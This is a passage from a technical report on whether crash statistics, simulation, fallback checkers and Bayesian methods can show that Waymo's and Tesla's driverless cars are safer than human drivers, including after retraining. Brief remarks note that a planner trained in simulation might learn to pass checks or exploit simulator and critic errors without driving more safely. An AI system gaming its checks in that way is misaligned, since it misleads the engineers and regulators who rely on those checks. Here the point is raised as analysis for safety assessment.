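Chance does not plausibly explain differences this large. The intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. They also assume that crashes are independent. That assumption is less certain for a fleet than for human drivers because every car runs similar software. The San Francisco power outage stopped hundreds of Waymo cars on the same day. If a rare condition caused crashes across a fleet in the same way, a sudden cluster could follow years of good data.

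The reduction has been fairly stable. The first peer-reviewed version of the comparison, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles and found 85% fewer injury crashes. A second peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types.

The benefit varies by crash type. In the latest data, Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. It had 7 with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. It had 88 of these, compared with an expected 169.

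Rear-end crashes matter for the fallback layer because a checker that brakes needlessly raises the risk of being hit from behind. According to Smart Cities Dive, an independent study of Waymo's crashes found that its cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. So needless braking has not made Waymo's cars more likely than human-driven ones to be hit from behind. It may still cause some of these crashes, since a car that never braked without reason might be hit even less often.

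That independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers read the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For example, they classed a crash as unlikely to be reported if someone complained of pain but left the scene. They counted 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

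The 68% reduction depends on the researchers' judgment about which crashes to exclude, but it is not very sensitive to that judgment. If they had wrongly excluded 32 crashes, half the number they counted, the reduction would still be 53%.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, saying it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference. Its most severe category includes deaths, so the comparison can contain at most three fatal crashes, not counting any for which Waymo has not obtained a police report.

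At least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in one of the other vehicles. With one fatal crash in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, and with three, it is about 2.9. Both limits are above the national rate of 1.26, so the record is not yet enough to conclude that Waymo's rate is lower. With no fatal crashes, the limit would have been 1.1, slightly below the national rate.

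The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts each time one of its vehicles is in a crash. A two-car collision that kills one person adds one death but two crashed vehicles. Waymo gives the example of all police-reported crashes in 2022, which amounted to 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Counting vehicles in fatal crashes would raise the human rate and make it easier to beat. But the national rate also includes fast rural roads, where crashes are more often deadly than on the city streets in Waymo's comparison, and excluding those roads would lower it.

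Waymo's cars may reduce deaths roughly as much as they reduce serious injuries, which would already make them far safer than human drivers. That is a reasonable guess, but driverless cars can fail in ways that human drivers rarely do, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath, and the ratio of deaths to injuries in such failures may be quite different.

Waymo also cites a simulation study of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, particularly because Waymo's cars do not speed or drive drunk. But the result comes from Waymo's own simulation, so it cannot substitute for a death rate measured on the road.

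### Disputes over the human benchmark

News reports often give the number of crashes without the miles driven. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. Robotaxi companies also report crashes that human drivers would ignore. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% of the collisions Waymo reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

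Human drivers leave about a third of their injury crashes unreported, according to the NHTSA estimate that Waymo uses, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Waymo acknowledges that this estimate is national and that reporting habits differ between cities. Even without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

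Estimates of Waymo's safety in San Francisco differ widely, possibly because of how crashes are reported. IIHS found Waymo's crash rate only 35% lower than the human rate there, the smallest reduction in the three cities with substantial data. Waymo's comparison of injury crashes shows a 90% reduction in San Francisco, the largest of any city. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes are reported to the police. If San Francisco's drivers seldom report minor collisions, the measured human rate is too low, especially in comparisons that include minor collisions. In Austin, IIHS found Waymo's rate 4% higher than the human one, but the sample was small.

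Crash comparisons should account for where cars drive, because robotaxis spend more of their time in busy districts than ordinary cars do. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles downtown should be compared with 4.8, the average human drivers would have with that mix of roads. If the fleet has 1 crash per million miles, its rate is 64% below 2.8 and 79% below 4.8.

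Waymo makes this adjustment and publishes its mileage for small map areas, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if Waymo does a larger share of its driving then than human drivers do. If Waymo pauses service in dangerous weather, that makes the benchmark too high.

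More importantly, the comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo says its freeway mileage is still too limited to analyze, so the published comparison excludes the kind of driving involved in both of its 2026 recalls over closed freeway lanes.

Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers its injury rate. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Airbag crashes fell by the same 82%, so empty seats cannot explain much of the benefit.

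Empty miles also mean that a robotaxi trip takes more driving than the same trip in one's own car. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, it would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, still 64% below the human rate.

Waymo's crash counts include every crash in which another vehicle touched its car, regardless of fault. They include the fatal collision in San Francisco, for example, even though the Waymo car was stationary. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS findings, reports that Level 4 cars were seldom the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash. Insurance claims are another indicator of responsibility. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

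Counting all crashes has an advantage over RSS because it includes crashes where the car brakes abruptly but legally and gets hit from behind. However, Waymo leaves out crashes where nothing touched its car, because police data do not include such vehicles either. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the comparison excludes that crash.

The human average includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone, and a Streetsblog USA headline calls the human safety bar "way too low". If sober, attentive drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's reduction compared with them would be 64%. Waymo answers that comparing itself with all drivers shows its effect on present road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. A related complaint is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. Waymo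 can partly answer this with the Swiss Re study, in which it still had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

None of these disputes comes close to removing the difference. There is good evidence that Waymo's service injures fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do, but claims about freeways or deaths are not yet well supported.

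### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla's robotaxi system is closer to pure end-to-end, so its record tests how much the statistical argument can establish for such systems. Tesla began removing the human safety monitors from its robotaxis on January 22, 2026. In July, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported the company's claim of a clean record. Even with no crashes, 380,000 miles could only show that the crash rate is below about 8 per million miles, which is roughly twice the human rate of police-reported crashes.

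*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted federal reports of three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September, for a total of 24 in nearly 2 million driverless miles. Another 19 crashes happened with a monitor in the car, but they are weak evidence about driverless safety because a monitor can prevent crashes that the software would have caused.

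These numbers do not support the newsletter's title. Tesla's 24 crashes in 2 million miles amount to 12 per million, but they include minor contacts, so this rate cannot be compared with human drivers' 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. In the IIHS study, 22% of robotaxi crashes were serious enough to report to police. If the same share applied to Tesla, about 5 of its 24 crashes would count, or 2.6 per million miles, with an interval from about 0.8 to 6. Tesla's share may be higher because NHTSA has since raised its reporting threshold. If half the crashes counted, the rate would be 6 per million. Tesla could therefore be better or worse than human drivers on this measure.

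Tesla's record looks better on injuries. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash with an injury, which sent someone to the hospital. In 2 million miles, human drivers would have about 6 or 7 injury crashes at the rate in Waymo's benchmark for Austin, but about 4 at the rate for Phoenix. Tesla's count is statistically significantly lower than the Austin figure but not the Phoenix one. The result therefore depends on where Tesla's cars drove, and an outsider would need its mileage by area to settle it. Human drivers would have less than one serious-injury crash in 2 million miles, so Tesla's record is too short to support any claim about serious injuries or deaths.

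Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox, although it counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox. Tesla's much larger experience with supervised driving cannot make up for the missing data. Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that the federal records of Tesla crashes are also partly redacted.

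Headlines about crashes of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, combine driverless service with tests that had a driver. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in the car's first two months of service. *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, from Webtekno, adds that four of them happened in driverless service, at about 5 miles per hour or less, and that the two with injuries happened in faster tests with a driver.

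Crash statistics miss dangerous behavior that hasn't caused a crash. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists three videos and no crashes. A fleet of about 1,000 cars could speed past schools for a long time before its injury rate showed the risk.

### Which part of the system earned the record

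A crash rate measures the combined performance of the planner, the checker, the maps and the remote staff, so it cannot show how much the fallback layer contributes, however many miles the fleet drives. The following example compares three imaginary systems with the same crash rate and assumes that one in ten unsafe plans that the checker misses leads to a crash. All figures are per million miles, except the checker's miss rate.

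| | Weak planner, good checker | Good planner, useless checker | Better planner, intrusive checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans | 1,000 | 6 | 3 |
| Share the checker misses | 0.5% | 100% | 50% |
| Crashes from missed plans | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Crashes from needless braking | 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Total crashes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Crashes without the checker | 100 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The checker prevents more than 99% of the crashes in the first system, has no effect on the number in the second, and doubles it in the third. The statistical argument applies equally to all three, which is a strength if the only question is whether passengers and pedestrians are safe. But a safety case that puts the planner outside the trusted base would be sound only for a system like the first, and the crash record is no evidence that a real fleet resembles it.

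Crash records also reflect help from remote staff. The newsletter Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving the car, and in four of them the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. Waymo's remote staff advise the car rather than drive it, but Waymo says they helped it expand safely, so its crash record reflects their work too.

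To isolate the checker's contribution, a developer would have to publish how often the checker rejects a trajectory and what would have happened if the car had followed it. Engineers can estimate that outcome by simulating the rejected trajectory with traffic that reacts to the car. Suppose a checker rejects 500 trajectories per million miles, 20 of them end in a collision in simulation, and the substitute actions cause one collision that the rejected trajectories would have avoided. The checker then prevents a net 19 collisions per million miles. Because rejections are much more common than crashes, useful evidence would accumulate quickly.

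The developer would also need to count the unsafe plans that the checker accepted, which the developer cannot identify from the checker's logs. Crashes and near misses expose some of them, and a separate review with better information could find more. The simulation may also leave out pedestrians whom the car failed to detect, as in the SafetyNet experiment.

Another approach is to compare driving with and without the checker, as Vitelli and colleagues did with SafetyNet in simulation. A developer could not responsibly remove the checker from half of a driverless fleet on public roads. It could, however, run the checker in cars with safety drivers without letting it block any plans, record which plans it would have rejected, and see how often the driver had to step in.

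No robotaxi operator appears to publish how often its validation layer rejects a plan. Waymo's August 2026 description of its layer does not include this figure, and the files on its data page cover crashes, mileage and benchmarks. California's disengagement reports have counted the times a test car handed control to its human driver, which is a different event from a checker overruling a planner. Waymo could probably produce the figure, because it already uses its Critic to review the millions of miles its cars drive each week.

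## Whether evidence carries over when the model is retrained

Waymo's crash record comes from many successive versions of its software, but passengers ride only with the current one. In late October 2026, Alphabet's CEO said that Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). The statistical argument can use that total only if miles driven by older versions are evidence about the current one.

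### Why retraining can change behavior anywhere

A large neural network uses many of the same weights to handle cyclists, construction zones and school buses. When developers retrain it on more examples of construction zones, weights change throughout the network, so the car may also behave differently near school buses. Most such changes are probably small or beneficial, but engineers will find a harmful one only if their tests happen to cover it.

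Replacing one module behind a fixed interface is easier to analyze. Suppose engineers replace the traffic-light detector in a modular stack, and the new one still labels each light red, yellow, green or unknown. They can run both detectors on the same million recorded images. If the two disagree on 300 images, engineers can look at all 300. For the other images, the rest of the software receives the same input as before.

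A new module can still cause problems in other modules. For example, a better object detector may draw tighter boxes around parked trucks, and a planner tuned to the old, looser boxes will then leave too little room. But the new detector can affect the planner only through the boxes, so engineers know to compare the old and new boxes.

In an end-to-end model like Waymo's, the parts exchange embeddings, and retraining can change what each number in an embedding means. Engineers therefore learn little by comparing the old numbers with the new ones. They can still compare object lists and final trajectories, but almost every trajectory will differ by a few centimeters. They need a way to decide which differences are dangerous, and designing a checker already requires solving that problem.

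An assessor also cannot assume that an update meant to fix a fault has removed it. Waymo resumed its freeway rides in late July 2026, after the recall over construction zones. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three of its cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, California, on November 5. A day later, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every market. The new software may still have been better than the old, since nobody outside Waymo knows how often the old version would have made these mistakes.

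### How many miles one version drives

Waymo adds about 50 million autonomous miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). That is roughly 3.8 million a week. Waymo does not appear to publish how often it releases new driving software, so the table assumes three release intervals and that the whole fleet switches at once. The table uses the human rates from Waymo's benchmark, the national death rate, and Waymo's own past rate of about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles.

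| New version every | Miles per version | Deaths expected at the human rate | Serious-injury crashes expected at the human rate | Injury crashes expected at Waymo's past rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 3.8 million | 0.05 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 4 weeks | 15.4 million | 0.19 | 3.2 | 10.4 |
| 13 weeks | 50 million | 0.63 | 10.5 | 34 |

A version with the same death rate as human drivers would have an 82% chance of getting through four weeks without a death, so four weeks without one is very weak evidence about a version's death rate. By the rule of three, showing a lower death rate than human drivers would take about 240 million miles without a death, or 62 weeks of driving by the whole fleet. Four weeks without a serious-injury crash would be just enough to show a lower rate of those crashes than human drivers have.

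Engineers also want to know whether a new version is worse than the last one. Waymo's fleet drives 15.4 million miles in four weeks, and if the new version were no worse, they would expect about 10 injury crashes in that time. An alarm set at 17 or more would then go off by chance less than 5% of the time. But a 50% higher injury-crash rate would fail to trigger the alarm about 60% of the time, and a doubled rate would fail to trigger it about 17% of the time. Releasing the new version to a tenth of the cars first would expose fewer people to a bad update, but those cars would need 40 weeks to drive as many miles.

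### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor often knows more about a system than its mileage, for example that engineers have verified part of it. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the driving record. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate. When failures are very rare, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete prior.

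In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence after the observed driving.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to a car that has driven $n$ miles without a death. Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that its death rate is at most $\epsilon$, and let $p$ be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The lowest possible confidence that the true rate is below $p$ is approximately

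$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

In the worst case, all the remaining probability lies just above $p$, because that is the unacceptable rate most likely to produce a clean record. With 90% prior confidence, the odds start at 9 to 1 in the car's favor, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The clean record must therefore be about 2.1 times as likely for the good car as for the bad one. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, this takes 69 million miles instead of their 275 million.

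The method requires more miles when prior confidence is weaker. With 50% prior confidence, the formula gives about 273 million miles, almost the same as the classical answer, and with 10% it gives 476 million. If there is one death, the version of the formula that allows for failures requires about 1.55 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. This is because the original beliefs allow for a good car that almost never kills anyone, so in the worst case, a death is strong evidence that the car is not the good one.

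Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasize in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the method is conservative only relative to the stated beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. The 69 million figure is therefore justified only if the 90% figure is.

The usual model also assumes that failures are independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for doubt about this assumption and find that further failure-free operation can eventually lower the assessor's confidence if that confidence was too weak at the start. A long failure-free record might come from a reliable system or from one that fails in clusters and has not yet encountered the conditions that cause them. The three Waymo cars in one construction closure are a small example of such a cluster.

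### Evidence from the previous version

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a new version, B, that the assessor believes is probably no worse than the old version, A. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate. The table shows how many miles B must drive without a death to support the same claim.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | New miles needed | Time at Waymo's current mileage |
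|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 5 weeks |
| 80% | About 170 million | 44 weeks |

Even 1% doubt that the retrained version, B, is as safe as version A adds 19 million miles to the number B must drive. In the worst case, A was almost perfect and retraining introduced a fault. A would then have had a clean record, so no number of miles driven by A can rule this out. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles for A even increase the number B needs, because they make it more likely that A was exceptionally good and so give more weight to the possibility that B is worse.

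In the 80% case, B needs more miles than A did, which looks absurd. This happens because the assessor had direct grounds for 90% confidence in A but believes only that B is probably no worse than A. If B also has strong evidence of its own, the assessor should use it.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a more recent example of how little old evidence may be worth. The software stays the same while conditions change from winter to summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 failure-free winter ones raises the assessor's confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. The 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter scenarios helps little. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues mention retraining as another change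 that makes old evidence uncertain, but leave software updates to future work.

### Staged deployment

A developer can also start with a more modest claim and extend it as experience accumulates. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this for aircraft. Flight tests might provide about 1,000 flights, whereas the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million. The tests can't support a claim about an aircraft type's whole life, but they may support one about a small fleet's first six months. If those months pass safely, they help support a claim about the next six.

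Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, call this confidence bootstrapping and calculate how fast a fleet may expand. If an assessor is 92% confident beforehand that the system contains no fault that could cause an accident, then after any amount of driving without an accident, the assessor can be 95% confident that there will be none in the next five times that amount.

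This is because of the remaining 8% chance that there is a fault. In the worst case, the fault is rare enough to have about a 70% chance of staying hidden during the past driving, but common enough to then have about an 83% chance of causing an accident in the next period. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 4.7%, and the full calculation gives 4.8%.

A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If the developer adds cars at a constant rate, the allowance lasts only about 1.45 times as long as the past period. After a year without an accident, the assessor is confident about roughly the next year and a half.

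The method suits a simple machine in a controlled place, such as a truck in a mine, better than a robotaxi. Few people would be 92% confident that a large learned driving system has no dangerous faults, and a single accident destroys that confidence. Bishop and colleagues consider a weaker version for the early testing of ordinary self-driving cars. They also note that the method assumes the software does not change, so a developer who updates it often must first show convincingly that each update does not reduce safety. A staged release cannot show this in advance, because it gathers evidence by exposing the public to the new version.

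### What a failure log leaves out

A developer might instead gather evidence about the checker, since it makes many more decisions than the car has crashes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) studies how detailed that evidence must be. In its example, the monitor in a doer/checker/fallback system either allows each plan or intervenes, and it can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous plan.

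Suppose the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor errs at most once in about 9 billion decisions. The monitor then makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. Salako and Muhammad ask how many more correct decisions it must make before the assessor's confidence returns to 95%. The answer is around 10¹⁰ if the log records only that an error occurred, but it can rise to about 10¹³ if the log also records the type of error.

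A more detailed log makes the assessor less confident because the worst case becomes more specific. A good monitor might sometimes brake needlessly but almost never allow a dangerous plan, so seeing a monitor allow one would be strong evidence that it is bad. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never make such an error, no finite number of correct decisions can outweigh one. An assessor who applies the same careful method to a less detailed log may believe that the answer is conservative when it is dangerously optimistic.

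A monitor that checks ten plans a second would need about 32,000 years of driving to make 10¹³ decisions. Waymo's fleet of 4,488 cars, driving day and night, would need about seven years. Salako and Muhammad warn that their targets are only illustrative, and consecutive decisions a tenth of a second apart are hardly independent. But their results apply only between significant software updates, so retraining the monitor would restart the count.

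### What simulation adds

Before release, a new version can do far more driving in simulation than on the road. Engineers can run the old and new versions through the same scenes, which removes much of the chance variation in crash counts. They should look at individual scenes as well as totals. If the old version crashes in 40 of 10,000 scenes and the new one in only 25, 10 of those 25 may still be scenes that the old version handled safely.

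Replaying recorded traffic, as NAVSIM does, works only if the new version drives almost exactly as the old one did. If it brakes a second earlier, the recorded car behind will drive into it, even though a real driver might have slowed down. A closed-loop simulator can let other road users respond, but the result depends on how realistic their responses are.

The same problem arises when engineers simulate the plans that a checker rejected. Salako and Muhammad warn that such reconstructions depend on the model and may not be definitive.

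Waymo's closed-loop Simulator can change the weather or time of day in a real scene from a text prompt and generate matching camera and lidar data. Waymo's Critic, the AI model that reviews driving, flags poor behavior in logs from the road. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the planner on them and tests the changes in the Simulator, where the Critic verifies the fix. In a separate loop, Waymo trains the planner by reinforcement learning entirely in simulation.

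Some simulated crashes are unavoidable, so Waymo also compares its software with models of human drivers. An earlier model, NIEON, estimates when a sober driver who is looking at the danger would react. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) uses NIEON to assess Waymo's software in reconstructed fatal collisions. The study measures how well the software responds once it is in a dangerous situation, not how well it avoids getting into one.

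In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with TU Delft. ReD simulates how a careful driver updates beliefs about other people's intentions and chooses between braking, swerving or both. It can also slow down early to avoid danger. ReD needs no human annotation, so Waymo could run it on thousands of scenes for every new software version. It sets a stricter standard than the average human driver, but the comparison is only as reliable as ReD's model of human behavior.

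Engineers can test a simulator by using it to predict something they can soon measure. For example, they might predict how often a new version will brake hard per 1,000 miles, release it to a few cars, and compare the prediction with the actual rate. They can also recreate real encounters and see whether the simulated car does what the real one did, or run the perception software on real and synthetic images of the same scene and compare the results. Waymo describes its simulations as realistic and physically correct, but its description includes no results from such tests.

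These tests work best for common events. A simulator may predict hard braking accurately and still be wrong about how a child runs into the road or how a car behaves in deep water. Road driving provides the least data for checking the simulator on these rare cases.

### The circularity objection

Waymo developed its driving software, Simulator and Critic from the same Foundation Model. Waymo presents this as a strength because all three can benefit from an improvement to the shared model, but they can also share its blind spots.

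If the training data lacks flooded roads, for example, the gap could affect the Simulator and the Critic as well as the planner and a learned checker. If the Simulator models deep water as an ordinary wet surface and the Critic approves the drive, the software passes the test. Training the planner in the Simulator can make this worse by rewarding behavior that succeeds only because the Simulator or the Critic is wrong.

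The three systems do not have to share every error. Waymo adapts the Foundation Model separately to each task, and the Critic can spend more time than the planner analyzing a scene and can use footage of how it ended. If a car enters a closed lane and workers then wave it to a stop, a reviewer with the whole recording has much better evidence that the lane was closed than the planner had.

Real driving provides a stronger check, because crashes happen whether or not the Simulator predicted them, and other people often report them. Waymo says that no amount of simulation can replace its driverless experience. But the Critic selects which of the many uneventful miles to examine, so it may miss less obvious mistakes, such as passing too close to a cyclist who does not complain.

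Human review could catch some of these mistakes, especially if people also examined a random sample of drives that the Critic had approved. Waymo says it releases an update only after its safety framework confirms the absence of unreasonable risk. People presumably take part in that decision, but Waymo does not explain how in its account of the learning loops. ReD also helps because it is based on a neuroscience theory of human behavior, not on the Foundation Model. It can still inherit an error if engineers test it in an inaccurate simulated scene.

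The construction-zone incidents suggest that these safeguards do not always work. If Waymo tested its summer fix the way it describes, the software passed its Simulator and Critic, but a car running it still drove into a closure in November.

### A stable checker as an anchor

A developer could try to keep evidence from old versions useful by leaving the fallback layer unchanged while retraining the planner. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a simple safety subsystem without machine learning catches most dangerous failures, the car's overall failure rate may stay low and roughly constant while the learned part changes.

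Bishop and colleagues call this only a first approximation, because retraining changes the failures that the monitor has to catch. Even if the monitor is unchanged, its miss rate can rise so much that a better planner makes the car more dangerous. If retraining cuts unsafe plans from 100 to 50 per million miles but the miss rate rises from 1% to 10%, five unsafe plans per million miles get through instead of one. For this reason, they say that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness independently of the particular vehicle.

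A proof about the checker's rules carries over better than the checker's measured miss rate, because the proof does not depend on the planner. A verified layer could also justify strong prior confidence in each new version. But even with 90% prior confidence in a death rate one-hundredth of the human rate, the required 69 million miles without a death would take 18 weeks at Waymo's current mileage. That much confidence would be hard to justify for any layer that relies on learned perception.

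The checker's inputs also have to stay the same. If the checker reads an object list from the planner's encoder, retraining the encoder changes the list, and a checker with unchanged code may start to miss pedestrians. Waymo's layer seems to have this weakness because it uses the model's structured outputs and is itself partly learned. A developer could give the checker its own frozen perception network, but that network would fall behind the best available one. New cities and new kinds of road users would eventually require an update too. Waymo's trouble with construction zones shows why a developer may not want to leave a checker unchanged for years.

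A stable checker would still be useful for comparing versions. If it rejected 500 plans per million miles, as in the earlier example, Waymo's fleet would record about 1,900 rejections a week. A 10% rise would add 190, far more than chance would explain if the rejections were independent. Engineers could notice within a week a change that would take much longer to appear in injury crashes. A drop in rejections would be harder to interpret, since the new planner might have learned to pass the checks without driving more safely.

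## What standards, regulators and published safety cases require

None of the main standards or laws for driverless cars requires a checker independent of the planner, or sets a crash rate that a developer must demonstrate with a stated level of confidence. Most of the newer rules require a safety case, or something close to one, and the ability to reach a minimal risk condition. A pure end-to-end system could in principle meet both requirements.

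### Stopping safely and checking plans

The EU's approval rules show why requiring a car to reach a minimal risk condition is weaker than requiring it to have a checker. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated car to perform a minimal risk maneuver when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain, when a failure prevents it from driving, and after a collision. None of these conditions applies when the planner is running normally but outputs a path that would hit a pedestrian.

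The duty does require some separation, because a driving network cannot pull the car over if its own computer loses power. But the backup device does not have to inspect trajectories, and a developer could add such a device to a pure end-to-end system without making the network's plans easier to check.

The EU rules also require the car to detect the risk of a collision and to brake or steer to avoid it. This requirement concerns the car's capabilities, so the learned planner may be the component that meets it.

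### Engineering standards

Five standards are relevant, and US developers follow them voluntarily. UL 4600 covers the safety of autonomous products. ISO 26262 covers faults in car electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving systems as a whole.

| Standard | Main requirement | Could a pure end-to-end system meet it? |
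|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | A safety case with evidence for its claims, an independent assessment, and indicators that show whether the claims still hold on the road | Yes, if the developer can justify trust in the network itself |
| ISO 26262 | Measures against hardware failures and design faults, stricter for more dangerous hazards | Hard at the strictest level, because its software methods do not suit learned weights |
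| ISO 21448 | Reduction of fault-free hazards until the remaining risk meets criteria that the developer sets | In principle, mainly through testing |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the AI, control of its training data, and an argument that it meets the requirements | In principle; monitors and redundancy are options |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Guidance on design, testing and monitoring after release | Yes, since it is guidance |

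ISO 26262 comes closest to describing a fallback layer. It lets engineers split a safety requirement between two elements, a step called ASIL decomposition. For example, the requirement might be that the car never carries out a trajectory that would hit a pedestrian, rated at the strictest level, ASIL D. Engineers can then build both elements to level B, one to C and the other to A, or one to D and the other to QM (quality management), which means ordinary good development practice. The last option suits a learned planner with a simple checker. The planner is built to QM and the checker to D, so the safety case doesn't rely on the planner to meet the requirement.

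Under this split, each element must satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the two must be independent enough that one fault cannot defeat both. If the checker reads an object list, the software that produces the list also has to meet level D, because the checker cannot satisfy the requirement without the list. A developer who uses the split to avoid certifying a learned planner may therefore still have to certify learned perception.

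Even a perfect split would cover only malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers performance limits, such as a detector's failure to find pedestrians in heavy rain (ISO, 2022, introduction). Engineers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such errors, then improve the design or restrict where the car drives. They must also argue that the risk from conditions nobody has found yet is low enough. Adding a checker is one possible improvement, as are a better camera and more training data.

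ISO/TS 5083 covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and an ISO draft includes a clause on describing the safety case. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems* exempts any system in operation or under development before its publication, which probably includes many of the systems now on the road.

### The UN regulations

The United Nations vote of June 24, 2026 covered two texts with largely the same technical requirements. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which does not bind any country directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the underlying 1998 agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the regulation, and to explain why if it decides it cannot. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, which allows a car approved in one participating country to be recognized in others, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The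 UN GTR for ADS*.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on July 30, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

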